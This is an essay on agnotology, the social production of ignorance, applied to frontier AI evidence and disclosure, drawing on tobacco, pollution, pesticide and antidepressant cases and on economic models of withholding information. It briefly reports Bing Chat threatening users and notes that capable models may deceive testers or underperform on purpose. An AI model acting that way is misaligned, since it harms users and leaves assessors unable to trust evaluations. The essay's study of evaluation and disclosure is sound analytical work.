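# Socially produced ignorance about frontier AI: research not done, evidence withheld, and who decides what assessors see

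## What it means for ignorance to be socially produced

Agnotology is the study of how people and institutions produce and maintain ignorance. Historians of science built the field on cases such as cigarettes and military secrets, and scholars have since applied it to artificial intelligence. The field starts from the observation that ignorance has different causes, including other people's decisions.

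Suppose a company releases a new chatbot and a journalist asks four questions about it, none of which gets an answer, each for a different reason. Nobody knows how ten thousand copies of the chatbot will behave when they bargain with one another, because that hasn't happened yet. Nobody knows whether it gives worse advice about caste disputes than about racial ones, because no funder has paid for the study that Indian civil society groups have asked for. The company knows how often the chatbot helped with dangerous requests in its own tests, but has decided not to publish the figure. It could probably find out from its usage logs whether months of heavy use make lonely teenagers lonelier, but its lawyers would rather nobody looked, because a bad answer might turn up in court.

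Only the bargaining copies fit the everyday picture of ignorance, in which research has not got that far yet. The caste study is *undone science*, research that some group has identified as needed but that is unfunded, unfinished or ignored. The test figure is *withheld evidence*, a finding that its holder does not share. If the company published the tests that its model passed and left out that figure, it would be practising *selective disclosure*, which means publishing only some of one's evidence, chosen by what it shows. The search that the lawyers would rather avoid is a case of *strategic ignorance*, which means not knowing, or appearing not to know, when that serves one's own interests.

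### Research nobody does and answers nobody wants

Countless questions have never been studied, and most of them are no loss. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) reserves the term "undone science" for research that social movements or other civil society organisations have identified as potentially of broad benefit. A funder or a research community may judge the same research not worth doing, so calling it "undone" takes a side in an argument about priorities.

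They explain such gaps without assuming a conspiracy. Elites set the agendas of public and private funders, and research is expensive, so the work that gets done tends to follow the assumptions and interests of privileged groups. They add that this is only a tendency, because funders differ, elites disagree among themselves, and some projects need no grant. Identifying a gap also doesn't mean it can be filled. In a dispute over chlorinated chemicals around the Great Lakes, campaigners argued that regulators could never finish testing the substances one at a time, because there were tens of thousands of them, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

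Strategic ignorance is ignorance that benefits someone. Linsey McGoey introduced the term to sociology, and *The logic of strategic ignorance* (McGoey, 2012) treats ignorance as "a productive asset", though most people see it as an obstacle to power. Her definition, quoted in *How to study strategic ignorance in organizations*, includes "deliberate insulation from unsettling information" and the use of unknowns to deny liability after a disaster. In an interview with New Humanist, she says psychologists use the term for a person's avoidance of uncomfortable facts, while she uses it for something that organisations also do, with more power behind it.

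Many companies cultivate ignorance "as a kind of insurance policy", Proctor (2008) writes in *Agnotology*, on the theory that what you don't know can't hurt you. After a legal settlement in 1998 put tens of millions of internal tobacco industry documents on the internet, many firms revised their rules about which records to keep. The law limits this strategy to some extent. Under what American lawyers call the ostrich instruction, deliberately avoiding knowledge of one's own illegal acts is no defence. McGoey cites the conviction of executives at the energy company Enron, who could and should have known about the fraud there, but she regards Enron as a fairly isolated case.

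The definition awkwardly covers both not knowing and appearing not to know. An executive who never commissioned the relevant study is ignorant, while one who read it and professes surprise is withholding evidence. Outsiders may be unable to tell these cases apart, even though the remedy for the first is to make the company do research and the remedy for the second is to make it disclose what it already has.

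### The word, and what separates the subject from the study of uncertainty

In 1992, Robert Proctor, a historian of science now at Stanford, asked the linguist Iain Boal for a name for the study of socially produced ignorance. Boal coined one that spring from a negating prefix and the Greek root for knowing. A similar word, "agnoiology", already existed, but writers had mostly used it for things that human beings can never know, whereas Proctor wanted a word for ignorance that has a history. They first spelled the new word "agnatology", then changed it to "agnotology" after a few biologists complained that it encroached on the study of jawless (agnathic) fish and others pointed out that "agnate" already means a relative.

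The older spelling appeared in Proctor's 1995 book on the politics of cancer research, according to the sociologist Peter Wehling's history of the field, *Why Science Does Not Know* (2021). The word caught on with *Agnotology* (2008), a collection of essays edited by Proctor and Schiebinger. They contrasted the subject with epistemology, the study of how we know, and argued that "how or why we don't know" is often just as important. Their second collection, *Ignorance Unmasked* (2025), extends the work to deepfakes and algorithms that amplify misinformation.

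Researchers who study uncertainty try to establish how much is unknown, while agnotologists study why it is unknown. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that a model will fail in some way at between 2 and 20 per cent. That interval would be just as wide if the missing data had never existed as it would be if the developer had them and had not released them. The reason the data are missing affects what anyone should do next, because time and research money will narrow the interval in the first case but not in the second.

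Ignorance can have social causes without anyone intending it, so asking why something is unknown does not necessarily accuse anyone. Wehling gives the example of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Industry did some risk assessment before mass production began in the 1930s, but no scientist considered that the chemicals might rise to the stratosphere and break up there. This ignorance came from what scientists had learned to look for. Wehling complains that agnotology began with a broad programme but went on to study almost nothing except doubt deliberately spread by powerful businesses. Proctor himself warned in the 2008 collection that the idea of ignorance as a deliberate product "easily lends itself to paranoia".

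### Who holds the evidence on frontier AI

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, whether or not the public can use it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) includes systems no more than a year behind the best, so the systems that qualify keep changing. The companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the *developers*. *Outside evaluators* are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety claims. They include research groups such as METR and Apollo Research, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. An *assessor* is anyone who must judge the risk from the evidence available, which could be an outside evaluator, a regulator, a parliament or a scientific panel whose members may never have used the model.

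Assessors who cannot run their own tests depend on documents. A *system card* is a developer's account of how a model behaves, what risks it poses and how it was tested. It usually comes out with the model and often cites outside evaluators' findings. A *risk report* is a developer's written case that the risk from its models is at a stated level. The version that outsiders read may have *redactions*, which are passages that someone removed before others saw the text.

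How much evaluators can do depends on their access. With *black-box access*, they can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, as a customer does. *White-box access* also lets them examine the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers set by training) and activations (the values it computes while processing an input). Real arrangements often fall between the two. Neither kind by itself includes access to the company's own records, which might show how it trained the model, what earlier tests found, or who argued against the release.

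"Black box" also has a second meaning. People call a neural network a black box because someone who has all of its weights may still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. More access would not solve this problem, because the developer doesn't know either. Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argues that AI companies exploit confusion between the two meanings. *When the black box problem becomes the default message*, a blog post about her 2026 conference talk, reports that she accused the industry of deliberately blurring the line between what is truly unknowable about AI and what companies know but withhold, such as internal monitoring logs and unpublished results from testers who attacked a model to find its weaknesses.

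Nelson calls the general pattern "algorithmic agnotology", and has lectured on it at the University of Washington and at Harvard. Society + Technology at UW's *Distinguished lecture emphasizes policies can offset AI's agnotology* (2025) reports that she likened AI companies to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. The announcement for the Harvard lecture, Harvard History of Science's *The 2026 History of Science Frederick A. Jakobiec Public Lecture* (2026), makes the same connection between twentieth-century industry and algorithms. Her distinction between the unknowable and the unpublished is sound, and useful in arguments about AI risk. Her charge that the ignorance is produced on purpose needs more evidence. Proctor could quote the tobacco companies' own memos on the value of doubt, while a list of things that AI companies have not published is less direct evidence of intent.

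Much of the evidence on frontier AI starts inside a few companies because they hold the models and the records. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) recall in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that before 2020 researchers could get the code, models and methods behind most leading systems. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments now rest on public information and public products. These rarely reveal the precise test conditions, or whether the developer softened or dropped a bad result. When a developer does let an evaluator see more, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can influence what the evaluator examines, when, and what is published. Several of the Brundage group work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have some stake in their call for deeper access.

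They expect the insiders' advantage to grow. Developers may use their most dangerous systems only in-house, or offer versions with fewer safeguards to selected customers, and tests of the public product will then reveal little about these systems. Systems that combine several interacting models will be harder to understand from their final output. More capable models may also deceive their testers or underperform on purpose. Because criminals and states misuse AI, developers may publish less about how their safeguards work. Developers already withhold details of how a model might help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

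Few people would want those details in print. Proctor recognized this kind of ignorance from the start and called it "virtuous", noting that archaeologists keep the location of some digs secret for fear of looters. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more scrutiny of developers, likewise accept that many details relevant to safety and security are "legitimately confidential". They propose that independent auditors see such material under secure conditions and publish conclusions that everyone else can use. The fact that a company withholds information doesn't show whether doing so protects the public or the company.

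When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, he objected that policy should rest on empirical evidence. Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard of proof is self-defeating, because it delays the rules that would bring evidence out. Their reply is stronger when a developer already holds the evidence than when no evidence exists. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote as opponents, argue that estimates of catastrophic risk from AI mean little because there are no past data to calibrate them, and a disclosure rule cannot supply data on events that have never happened.

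### What a piece of evidence can show

In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web. Users found that it sometimes turned hostile and even threatened people. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind the behaviour. Casper and colleagues cite this as an example of selective disclosure and attribute it to public relations, since a report would have helped researchers but was not in the company's interest.

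Evidence of any kind on this subject can show up to three things: that something is unknown, why it is unknown, and that somebody meant it to be. In the Bing Chat case, researchers outside Microsoft have no full account of what went wrong. This is partly explained by the fact that the company had the records and published no report from them. Microsoft had a motive for keeping the cause unknown, but the episode doesn't show that it meant to do so. Legal caution or a shortage of engineers' time could have led to the same silence. It is also possible that nobody at Microsoft ever worked out the cause, in which case there was no finding to withhold.

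The question about intent is the hardest to answer, partly because, as McGoey argues, the most successful strategic ignorance is never detected. Missing proof of intent is therefore weak evidence of innocence, but it can't count as evidence of guilt either, because then no finding could count against the theory. Evidence such as a memo, a witness, or a decision by someone who demonstrably knew what it would hide could settle the matter. Even then, one would have to ask why the person hid it, since a developer that conceals a recipe for a weapon also intends the public not to know it.

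## Case histories from other industries

Scholars who study how other industries produced ignorance have drawn mostly on internal documents, interviews and fieldwork, and official registers of research. Internal documents are the best evidence of what executives intended. Fieldwork better explains how a question can go unstudied when nobody is trying to suppress it. Registers can show how much evidence is missing, but usually not who withheld it.

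### Proctor's classification

Proctor divides ignorance into three kinds. The first is a *native state*, what nobody has understood yet. Scientists usually think of ignorance this way, and they value it because it gives them something to work on. The second is a *lost realm*, or *selective choice*, which arises when people attend to one thing and so neglect another. The third is a *strategic ploy*, ignorance that someone deliberately creates and maintains by hiding knowledge or spreading doubt.

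Proctor's example of selective choice comes from Schiebinger's work on colonial botany. Europeans brought home potatoes and quinine, but not the knowledge of plants that women in the colonies used to prevent or end pregnancies. European governments wanted larger populations and had no use for that knowledge. Proctor thinks it possible that nobody ever decided to suppress it, and that the neglect was partly deliberate and partly careless. He admits that his distinctions are somewhat arbitrary.

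Proctor is firmer about the damage that neglect can do. He argues that some projects never get funded, errors can last for a very long time, and a lost document or an extinct species can't be recovered. He therefore rejects the view that research is like mowing a lawn, where it doesn't matter where you start because you cut all the grass in the end. An anonymous reviewer of one of his grant proposals took that view, insisting that science was biased "only in the past, but not in the present".

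### The tobacco papers

By the early 1950s there was strong evidence that cigarettes were killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. The manufacturers responded with a campaign to persuade people that this was unproven. Brown & Williamson, one of the manufacturers, wrote "Doubt is our product" in an internal memo in 1969.

Proctor, who has testified against the tobacco companies as an expert witness, describes how they set a standard of proof that no evidence could meet. They called epidemiology "mere statistics" and said that only laboratory experiments could show whether smoking caused cancer, knowing that such experiments probably couldn't. Small animals don't get cancer from breathing smoke, and human smokers take twenty years or more to develop it, which is longer than a rat lives. When scientists produced tumours by painting tobacco tar on the shaved backs of mice, the industry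 conceded only that smoke contained "mouse carcinogens". The only remaining option was to experiment on people, which would have been unethical.

The doubt kept people smoking and legislators cautious, and the companies later used it in court. Their lawyers argued that the science had been unsettled, so the companies had no duty to warn anyone. They also argued that everyone had always known cigarettes were dangerous, so smokers had only themselves to blame. To hold both positions, they had to separate the early folk wisdom that smoking was harmful from scientific proof, which they claimed came much later.

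The industry also paid for a great deal of real science. In *Agnotology in Action*, a published conversation with Peter Galison, a historian of physics who studies government secrecy, Proctor gives some figures. Between 1954 and the 1990s the companies put $450 million through a single body, the Council for Tobacco Research. Its grants supported more than 7,000 papers, and at least ten of the scientists it funded won Nobel Prizes. Most of the money went to virology, genetics, immunology and other subjects that pointed away from cigarettes. The council generally told its grantees to publish whatever they liked, and it had no need to falsify anything, because the bias lay in which questions it paid people to ask. (Philosophers have since built formal models of this kind of influence.)

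Proctor says that the intent appears only when one looks at all the research together. This overstates what the pattern can prove, because a charity with an honest interest in the biology of cancer might have funded a similar list of projects. The industry's own documents rule out such an honest interest, because they describe the council as a "front", a "shield" and "a successful defensive operation". In another document, the industry's public relations firm told the editors of a newsletter for doctors to emphasise "Controversy! Contradiction! Other Factors! Unknowns!" in their headlines.

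Historians rarely get such an archive. For other subjects they have had to rely on public records and trace people's careers, as Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway did. Their *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) follows the tobacco industry's methods into disputes over acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. Some of the same public relations firms and prominent scientists were involved in several of these disputes. The physicist Frederick Seitz, for example, directed a research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds and later helped found an institute that cast doubt on global warming.

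Galison recounts that in 2004 Oreskes examined the abstracts of nearly a thousand journal papers on climate change. Three quarters of them explicitly or implicitly accepted that human beings were causing it, and none took the opposite position, yet news programmes were still giving each side equal time. Her count shows that the public was badly informed about what scientists thought, but not why. Part of the reason is that journalists on short deadlines like a story with two sides.

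The motives for denying climate change are also less clear than in the tobacco case. Proctor sees both honesty and dishonesty among the deniers, and thinks many are really defending free markets against regulation. These people may believe what they say and still spread doubt effectively.

In all these cases, scientists had the answer and somebody made it look uncertain. Wehling points out that such histories do not challenge the comfortable idea that science would supply the truth if businesses left it alone. We can learn little from them about studies that scientists never did.

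### The air beside the refinery

The sociologist David Hess developed the theory of undone science in a 2007 book. He was interested above all in missing knowledge that would have helped campaigners challenge an industry or a government. In his account, funding is only part of the problem. Frickel and colleagues note that even when someone completes the research, other scientists may treat the results as tainted, and the researchers may lose standing.

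One case in their paper is about air pollution in Louisiana. People who live beside refineries and chemical plants often suspect that the fumes make them ill, but there is little research to show whether they are right. Gwen Ottinger, who trained as an engineer, studied how some of them tried to collect the missing data. Between 2001 and 2003 she volunteered ten hours a week at an environmental group in Oakland and then at another in New Orleans. She also interviewed more than fifty people, including activists, regulators and industry representatives.

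The residents used cheap air samplers they called buckets. A California engineering firm had designed the device in 1994, and the Oakland group adapted it for wide use. A bucket draws in air for a few minutes, so residents can sample the air when it seems worst, such as while a plant is burning off gas or just after an accident. Regulators and companies used steel canisters, and to measure general air quality they filled one over 24 hours every sixth day.

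The buckets had some credibility because activists and regulators used the same laboratory analysis, which federal rules specified. A US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) laboratory checked the device early on, so activists could answer the charge that the chemicals came from the bucket itself. Residents of the town of Norco documented very high concentrations of toxic compounds, and in 2002 Shell Chemical began its own extensive monitoring programme there.

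But Louisiana set its limits as averages over eight hours or a year, which gave regulators a reason to disregard the bucket samples. When activists announced that a sample taken near a refinery in New Sarpy contained 29 times the legal limit of benzene, experts rejected the comparison. Jim Hazlett, an official in the state's environment department, said a similar headline simply wasn't true. He was right in the narrow sense that a few minutes of bad air can't establish that an eight-hour average is too high. But the residents wanted to know whether short bursts of pollution were harming them. Neither the official method nor Shell's programme could answer that, because both were designed to measure long-term averages.

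No one in this case had to hide a result. The limits determined which measurements counted, so people never properly debated whether peaks or averages matter more for health. Ottinger's fieldwork is good evidence of how this happened, but not that the bursts were making people ill, which is still undone science.

Campaigners can also prevent research. Joanna Kempner and her colleagues interviewed 41 researchers at prestigious American universities about research they had decided not to do. Some avoided experiments on primates because they feared animal rights activists. Researchers who wanted to test whether alcoholics could learn to drink in moderation said that Alcoholics Anonymous had made the idea taboo by campaigning for lifelong abstinence. Kempner chose her fields to find the range of such experiences, so we can't tell from her interviews how common they are. Sahra Gibbon found a subtler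 obstacle at a British breast cancer charity. Most of the women she interviewed thought that laypeople should not influence what scientists study, so they gave little support to the few campaigners who wanted more research on environmental causes.

### Bees and test standards

In the winter of 2004–05, many American beekeepers began to lose between 30 and 90 per cent of their hives. The adult bees vanished, leaving behind the queen, the young and plenty of food. *Balancing Control and Complexity in Field Studies of Neonicotinoids* (Suryanarayanan, 2013) reported a consensus that several factors, including some farm pesticides, together caused the losses.

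In *Ignorance and industry*, Kleinman and Suryanarayanan argue that the bee colony collapses complicate the usual story about how companies produce ignorance. Bayer, which makes some of the suspected insecticides, did not need to copy the tobacco companies. Regulators expect safety studies to follow Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules for running and documenting tests. A company can follow the rules faithfully and still learn nothing about effects that are subtle or slow, or that appear only when chemicals combine. The ignorance could therefore exist even if Bayer's files contained no evidence of a secret plot. Kleinman and Suryanarayanan still think Bayer helped to define what counted as known and unknown about the collapses.

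*Ignorance loops* traces how gaps in regulators' knowledge of pesticide harm to bees perpetuated themselves. Until 2016, the only tests the EPA required on species that a pesticide was not meant to kill were for acute toxicity. Many chemicals that harmed bees without killing them outright therefore carried no warning, and farmers could spray them while bees were in the fields. In California, officials typically investigated a bee kill only if a pesticide with a warning label had caused it. Beekeepers therefore had little reason to report their losses, and regulators lacked data that might have led them to change the labels.

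### Antidepressants and the regulator's files

Sometimes a public body holds a list of the studies companies have run, and a researcher can compare it with what was published. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) did this in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* for 12 antidepressants that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1987 and 2004. A company that wants approval must register every trial it intends to rely on, state in advance how it will analyse the data, and report the results of that analysis. It also hands over the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians check. The company therefore can't drop a disappointing trial from this record or change afterwards which measurement counts as the main one.

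Turner's group extracted the results of 74 trials, with 12,564 patients, from the FDA's reviews. For the eight older drugs, they used paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They then searched for each trial in the medical literature and wrote to the manufacturer when they couldn't find one. They counted a trial as positive if the FDA had judged that the drug beat the placebo on the main outcome named in advance.

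| FDA's judgement | Journal article agreed | Journal article presented the trial as positive anyway | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have concluded that 94 per cent of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA put the figure at 51 per cent. In the 11 articles whose conclusions conflicted with the FDA's, the planned main result was not statistically significant. Nine left that result out, and the other two gave more prominence to another result that looked better.

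The group also compared how effective the drugs appeared in the journals and in the FDA's files. They used a standard measure of effect size, the difference between the average scores of patients on the drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Many reports did not give these numbers, so the group converted each trial's *p*-value into a *t* statistic and multiplied it by √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients on the drug and on placebo. The effect size was 0.31 across all the trials in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, about 32 per cent higher. It was higher in the journals for each of the 12 drugs, by between 11 and 69 per cent.

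This is unusually good evidence that selective disclosure took place and of how much there was. But Turner and colleagues say they can't tell who was responsible. The companies and researchers may not have submitted the unsuccessful trials, or the journals may have turned them down. The 11 articles with a substituted result are harder to blame on editors, since the authors wrote them, although a reviewer might have asked for a more exciting story. It also matters that the FDA had the negative results all along, while most of the doctors who prescribed the drugs didn't.

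In an update under the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials, or 47 per cent, up from 11 per cent for the older drugs by the later paper's count. The exaggeration of the effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05. Between the two sets of approvals, medical journals and then Congress had introduced new requirements for registering trials and reporting their results. These may well have helped, but four drugs are a small sample, and the newer trials were about three times as large. The group still found no published report of any of five negative trials of one drug, vilazodone.

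### Ways of not knowing

The tobacco companies lost the argument about intent because their files proved what they had known. McGoey studies how people avoid being shown to have known about a danger. The main case in her 2012 article is Ketek, an antibiotic that the FDA licensed and doctors later linked to liver failure. She argues that in drug regulation, doctors, officials and manufacturers often compete to show that they knew the least about a drug, because whoever knew about the danger is likely to be blamed after a disaster.

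The anthropologist Steve Rayner offered a more forgiving explanation in *Uncomfortable Knowledge* (2012). He argued that organisations have to simplify the world before they can act in it, and then have to keep out knowledge that would upset the simple version. He named four ways of doing this. One is *denial*, in which an organisation refuses to acknowledge the information, as the cigarette makers did when they pretended not to know that smoking was harmful. Another is *dismissal*, in which it briefly considers the information and rejects it as faulty or irrelevant, roughly as Louisiana's regulators did with the bucket samples. A third is *diversion*, in which it sets up another activity to draw attention away from the problem. The Council for Tobacco Research is an especially clear example of diversion.

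*Displacement* is the subtlest of the four. The organisation takes up the problem but manages a substitute for it, such as a computer model or an indicator. Shell's monitoring in Norco comes close, since the company tracked long-term averages while its neighbours worried about the spikes. Calling this displacement doesn't establish a motive, because Rayner's terms describe what organisations do with unwelcome knowledge. An engineer who ran the programme could have been entirely sincere.

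### Whether anyone meant it

Critics of agnotology often object that it infers intent from outcomes. The scholar sees that a company gained from ignorance and concludes that the company produced it. The objection has force against some work in the field, including Proctor's suggestion that a pattern of grants can reveal a conspiracy, but very little against the history of tobacco, where the evidence includes memos by the people involved.

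The best reply is to separate *intended ignorance* from *structural ignorance* and ask for different evidence of each. Ignorance is intended when someone acted to keep others from knowing something, or to avoid knowing it themselves. Showing this requires evidence of what that person knew and wanted at the time. Ignorance is structural when it follows from rules, funding or training and would probably have arisen whoever was in charge. A scholar can show this without a memo, but has to describe the mechanism and give some reason to think the knowledge was within reach. Otherwise the gap may just be Proctor's native state. The most convincing support is a comparison with a time or place that had different rules, which is why the second antidepressant study is so useful, even with its small numbers.

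Some structural causes lie within science itself. The bacteriologist Ludwik Fleck argued in 1935 that the training that lets scientists recognise a fact also makes them unable to see what contradicts it. Wehling describes a more recent study by June Jeon, who observed scientists giving up research topics when the grants ran out. They told themselves that a mature scientist is always open to new problems, and so lost sight of the political and economic pressure that had made them change topics.

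People can still be at fault when ignorance has structural causes. If a company learns that a test standard misses a real harm and then lobbies to keep the standard, the ignorance becomes intentional. Showing this requires separate evidence, such as records of the lobbying and of what the company knew.

Galison and Proctor disagree somewhat about how much intent matters. They discuss a 2005 American court case about a school textbook on "intelligent design", the claim that living things show signs of an intelligent designer. Proctor tends to think creationists are more honest than the tobacco industry, because they seem to believe what they say. Galison is less sure, since the plaintiffs had shown that the book was an old creationist text with "creationism" and related words replaced. Even so, he suggests that scholars should perhaps worry less about sincerity and more about the argument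 that there is always some doubt and nobody can act until it is gone. His advice makes sense for disclosure rules, which can work on honest and dishonest companies alike, but a court deciding whether to punish a company can't set intent aside so easily.

### Ignorance worth keeping

Another objection is that some ignorance is good, so not every gap is a scandal. Agnotologists mostly agree. Proctor observes that liberal states forbid the police to search a house without a warrant and keep jurors away from information that might prejudice them. In his conversation with Galison, he adds that openness can serve the wrong people. Philip Morris, he says, was behind two American laws of 1999–2000 that opened up the data behind government-funded research. The tobacco industry could then pick apart the studies that threatened it, while its own research stayed private.

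The philosopher Janet Kourany argues that some research should be left undone, such as the study of supposed differences in intelligence between men and women or between races. In a 2016 paper she pointed out that scientists have claimed to find such differences for centuries, and that the claims keep coming back even though other scientists keep correcting them. Researchers have also documented how publishing these claims harms the people concerned. Freedom of research already has accepted limits, such as the rules on experiments with human subjects, and Kourany argues that tighter restrictions are justified here too. But a restriction may also block the studies that would refute the claims. Someone must also decide which research to leave undone, and the scientists Kempner interviewed had often made that decision privately, sometimes out of fear, without any public discussion of whether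 the research was worth doing.

Galison approaches the subject through state secrecy, which he thinks has grown far too large. He says it expands in wartime and never fully shrinks back. During the First World War, the American government mostly protected particular facts, such as when a general would arrive in France. In the Second World War, it classified whole fields of research, including the physics of nuclear fission. After 2001, it extended secrecy to ordinary infrastructure and even to aspects of national monuments. By 2014, about 5.1 million Americans held security clearances, and the government put the annual cost of the system at about $15 billion. The CIA kept some First World War documents about invisible ink secret until 2011.

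Galison still thinks some secrets should be kept. He says that alarm at excessive secrecy is no reason to publish the recipe for nerve gas, which could get people killed. His main concern is that secrecy concentrates power, because people who don't know what is going on can't take part in decisions about it. He believes that secrecy left Congress, the courts and the public unable to judge the claims about nuclear weapons that led to the war in Iraq.

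He also rejects the argument that if individuals have a right to privacy, governments and companies must have one too. Privacy protects a weaker party from a stronger one, and a state or large corporation that conceals something from citizens is usually the stronger party. American law already treats corporations differently from people in this respect, since a corporation can't refuse to answer on the ground that it might incriminate itself. A company may still have good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting the trade secrets that AI developers cite when they redact reports, but it can't justify secrecy by claiming a person's right to privacy.

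Neither Kourany nor Galison sets out a formal test, but their arguments imply some conditions. Whoever withholds knowledge should be able to say what harm its release would do and to whom, and should withhold no more than is needed to prevent that harm. Withholding a recipe for nerve gas easily meets these conditions, but withholding an entire branch of physics is much harder to justify. Secrecy also needs a stronger justification when it protects the powerful from the people they affect. And someone independent should be able to examine the hidden material, as Brundage and colleagues propose for AI developers. The cigarette makers' secrecy about smoking would have failed all of these conditions. Releasing what they knew would mainly have hurt their own sales, and they hid it from the people who were getting cancer.

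## Models and experiments on missing evidence

An assessor who sees only what a developer has chosen to publish has to infer something about the rest. Economists have worked out how a careful reader should do this, using mathematical models in which one party has information that another wants. Philosophers of science have simulated what happens when readers take published results at face value. Experimenters, working mostly with students, have tested whether people avoid unwelcome information and whether they notice when others withhold it.

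### Silence as bad news

Suppose a developer has measured how reliably its AI system refuses dangerous requests, and everyone knows it has the result. It can publish the result or keep quiet, but it can't lie, perhaps because an auditor would catch it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate papers in 1981 that almost everyone in this position ends up publishing. If readers assume that silent developers are average, any developer with an above-average result gains by publishing it. Those still silent are now worse on average, so readers lower their estimate, and the best of the remaining developers publish too. This repeats until only a developer with the worst possible result has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this *unravelling*.

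Smith's Stanford teaching slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrate the argument with students' grades. Grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and at first only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. The silent students then average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would rather reveal. Once they do, the silent average drops to 2.45, and those between 2.45 and 2.9 want to reveal too. To prove the argument in general, let *P* be the quality that readers assign to a silent developer. A developer stays silent only if its result is below *P*. But if every hidden result is below *P*, so is their average, so *P* was too high. Readers can stop lowering *P* only when it reaches the bottom of the scale.

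If this argument held for AI companies, disclosure laws would be almost unnecessary, because assessors could treat every missing number as the worst possible number and developers would publish to escape the suspicion. But the argument holds only if publishing is free and readers know that the result exists, are suspicious enough, and can respond to small differences in what they believe.

Policymakers often have only a few options, so they can't respond to small differences. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) analyses such decision-makers and builds on earlier work showing that unravelling can fail for them. Suppose a regulator can only allow a system or block it, and allows any system whose expected quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 0.4. If all qualities are equally likely and no developer publishes, the expected quality of each system is 0.5 and the regulator allows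 them all. A developer whose system scores 0.95 then has no reason to publish, and its silence helps keep the average high enough for a system that scores 0.1 to be allowed too. The regulator could prevent this by refusing permission to any developer that doesn't publish.

Publishing may also have a cost, such as paying to verify a result or giving competitors an advantage. In the standard model, which goes back to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983), publication costs a fixed amount *c*, and a firm hides every result below a threshold *T*. At the threshold, *T* − *c* equals the average of the hidden results. On the scale from 0 to 1, that average is *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*. At a cost of 0.1, firms hide the bottom fifth of results, and at a cost of 0.5 they publish nothing.

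Smith points out that in this model, publication doesn't raise the average firm's price, because correct estimates must average out to the truth. Firms would therefore save money if they could all commit in advance to saying nothing. The public might still lose, since rivals and customers can learn from what firms disclose.

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) show in *Random Disclosure Costs* that if disastrous results are common enough, readers think so badly of silence that firms pay to publish bad news. It therefore doesn't follow, as economists have often inferred, that disclosure costs lead firms to withhold it.

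Firms sometimes hide good news instead, because disclosing it would hurt them. A company that reports strong demand for its product may attract new rivals. Smith describes a model by Wagenhofer in which another party can harm the firm and is more likely to do so when the news is good. In this model, the firm sometimes publishes only middling results. A developer whose system had become unexpectedly good at finding security holes might be in that position, because the news could attract regulators as well as customers. If the developer stayed silent, an assessor who always took silence as a sign of weakness would underestimate what the system can do.

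### When the developer may have nothing to publish

In 1985 the accounting theorist Ronald Dye identified a more basic problem. Unravelling depends on readers knowing that the evidence exists. If some developers have no result and can't prove it, a developer with a bad result can pass for one of them.

Let *q* be the chance that the developer has a result, *μ* the average quality of all systems, and *F*(*T*) the share of systems whose quality is below *T*. A developer with a result hides it if it is below the threshold *T* that solves this equation:

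*T* = [(1 − *q*) × *μ* + *q* × *F*(*T*) × (average quality below *T*)] ÷ [(1 − *q*) + *q* × *F*(*T*)]

The right-hand side is a careful reader's estimate of a silent developer's quality. It averages over developers that have no result, whose quality is typical on average, and developers that are hiding a bad result. At the threshold, this estimate equals the developer's own result, so the developer has no reason to prefer publishing or hiding it.

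Suppose again that every quality from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Then *μ* is 0.5, *F*(*T*) is *T*, and the average below *T* is *T*/2. The equation simplifies to *qT*² + 2(1 − *q*)*T* − (1 − *q*) = 0, so *T* = √(1 − *q*) ÷ (1 + √(1 − *q*)).

| Chance that the developer has a result | It hides results below | Chance that it is silent | Share of silences that conceal a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
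| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

In the first row, half of all developers have nothing to publish, and their average quality is 0.5. Another 21 per cent withhold results below 0.41, which average 0.21. The two groups together average 0.41, so a developer with a result of exactly 0.41 gains nothing by publishing it. Even when readers are 99 per cent sure that a result exists, developers withhold the worst 9 per cent of results.

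Developers that really have no result are rated too low. When the chance of having a result, *q*, is 90 per cent, a careful reader rates a silent developer at 0.24, although developers with no result deserve 0.5 on average. They would benefit from an auditor who could inspect their records and confirm that nobody ran the test. Such an auditor would also make it harder for other developers to hide a poor result by staying silent. A law requiring the test would do the same by bringing *q* close to 1.

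Smith thinks disclosure costs better explain withholding when managers obviously have the information, for example when they redact contracts they must file with regulators. Dye's model fits clinical trials better, because outsiders can't tell when the results will arrive. Both explanations apply to AI developers. Outsiders know that a developer has usage logs, but can't tell whether anyone has searched them for signs of harm. Redactions in a risk report are similar to those in the contracts, because a blacked-out passage shows that the information exists.

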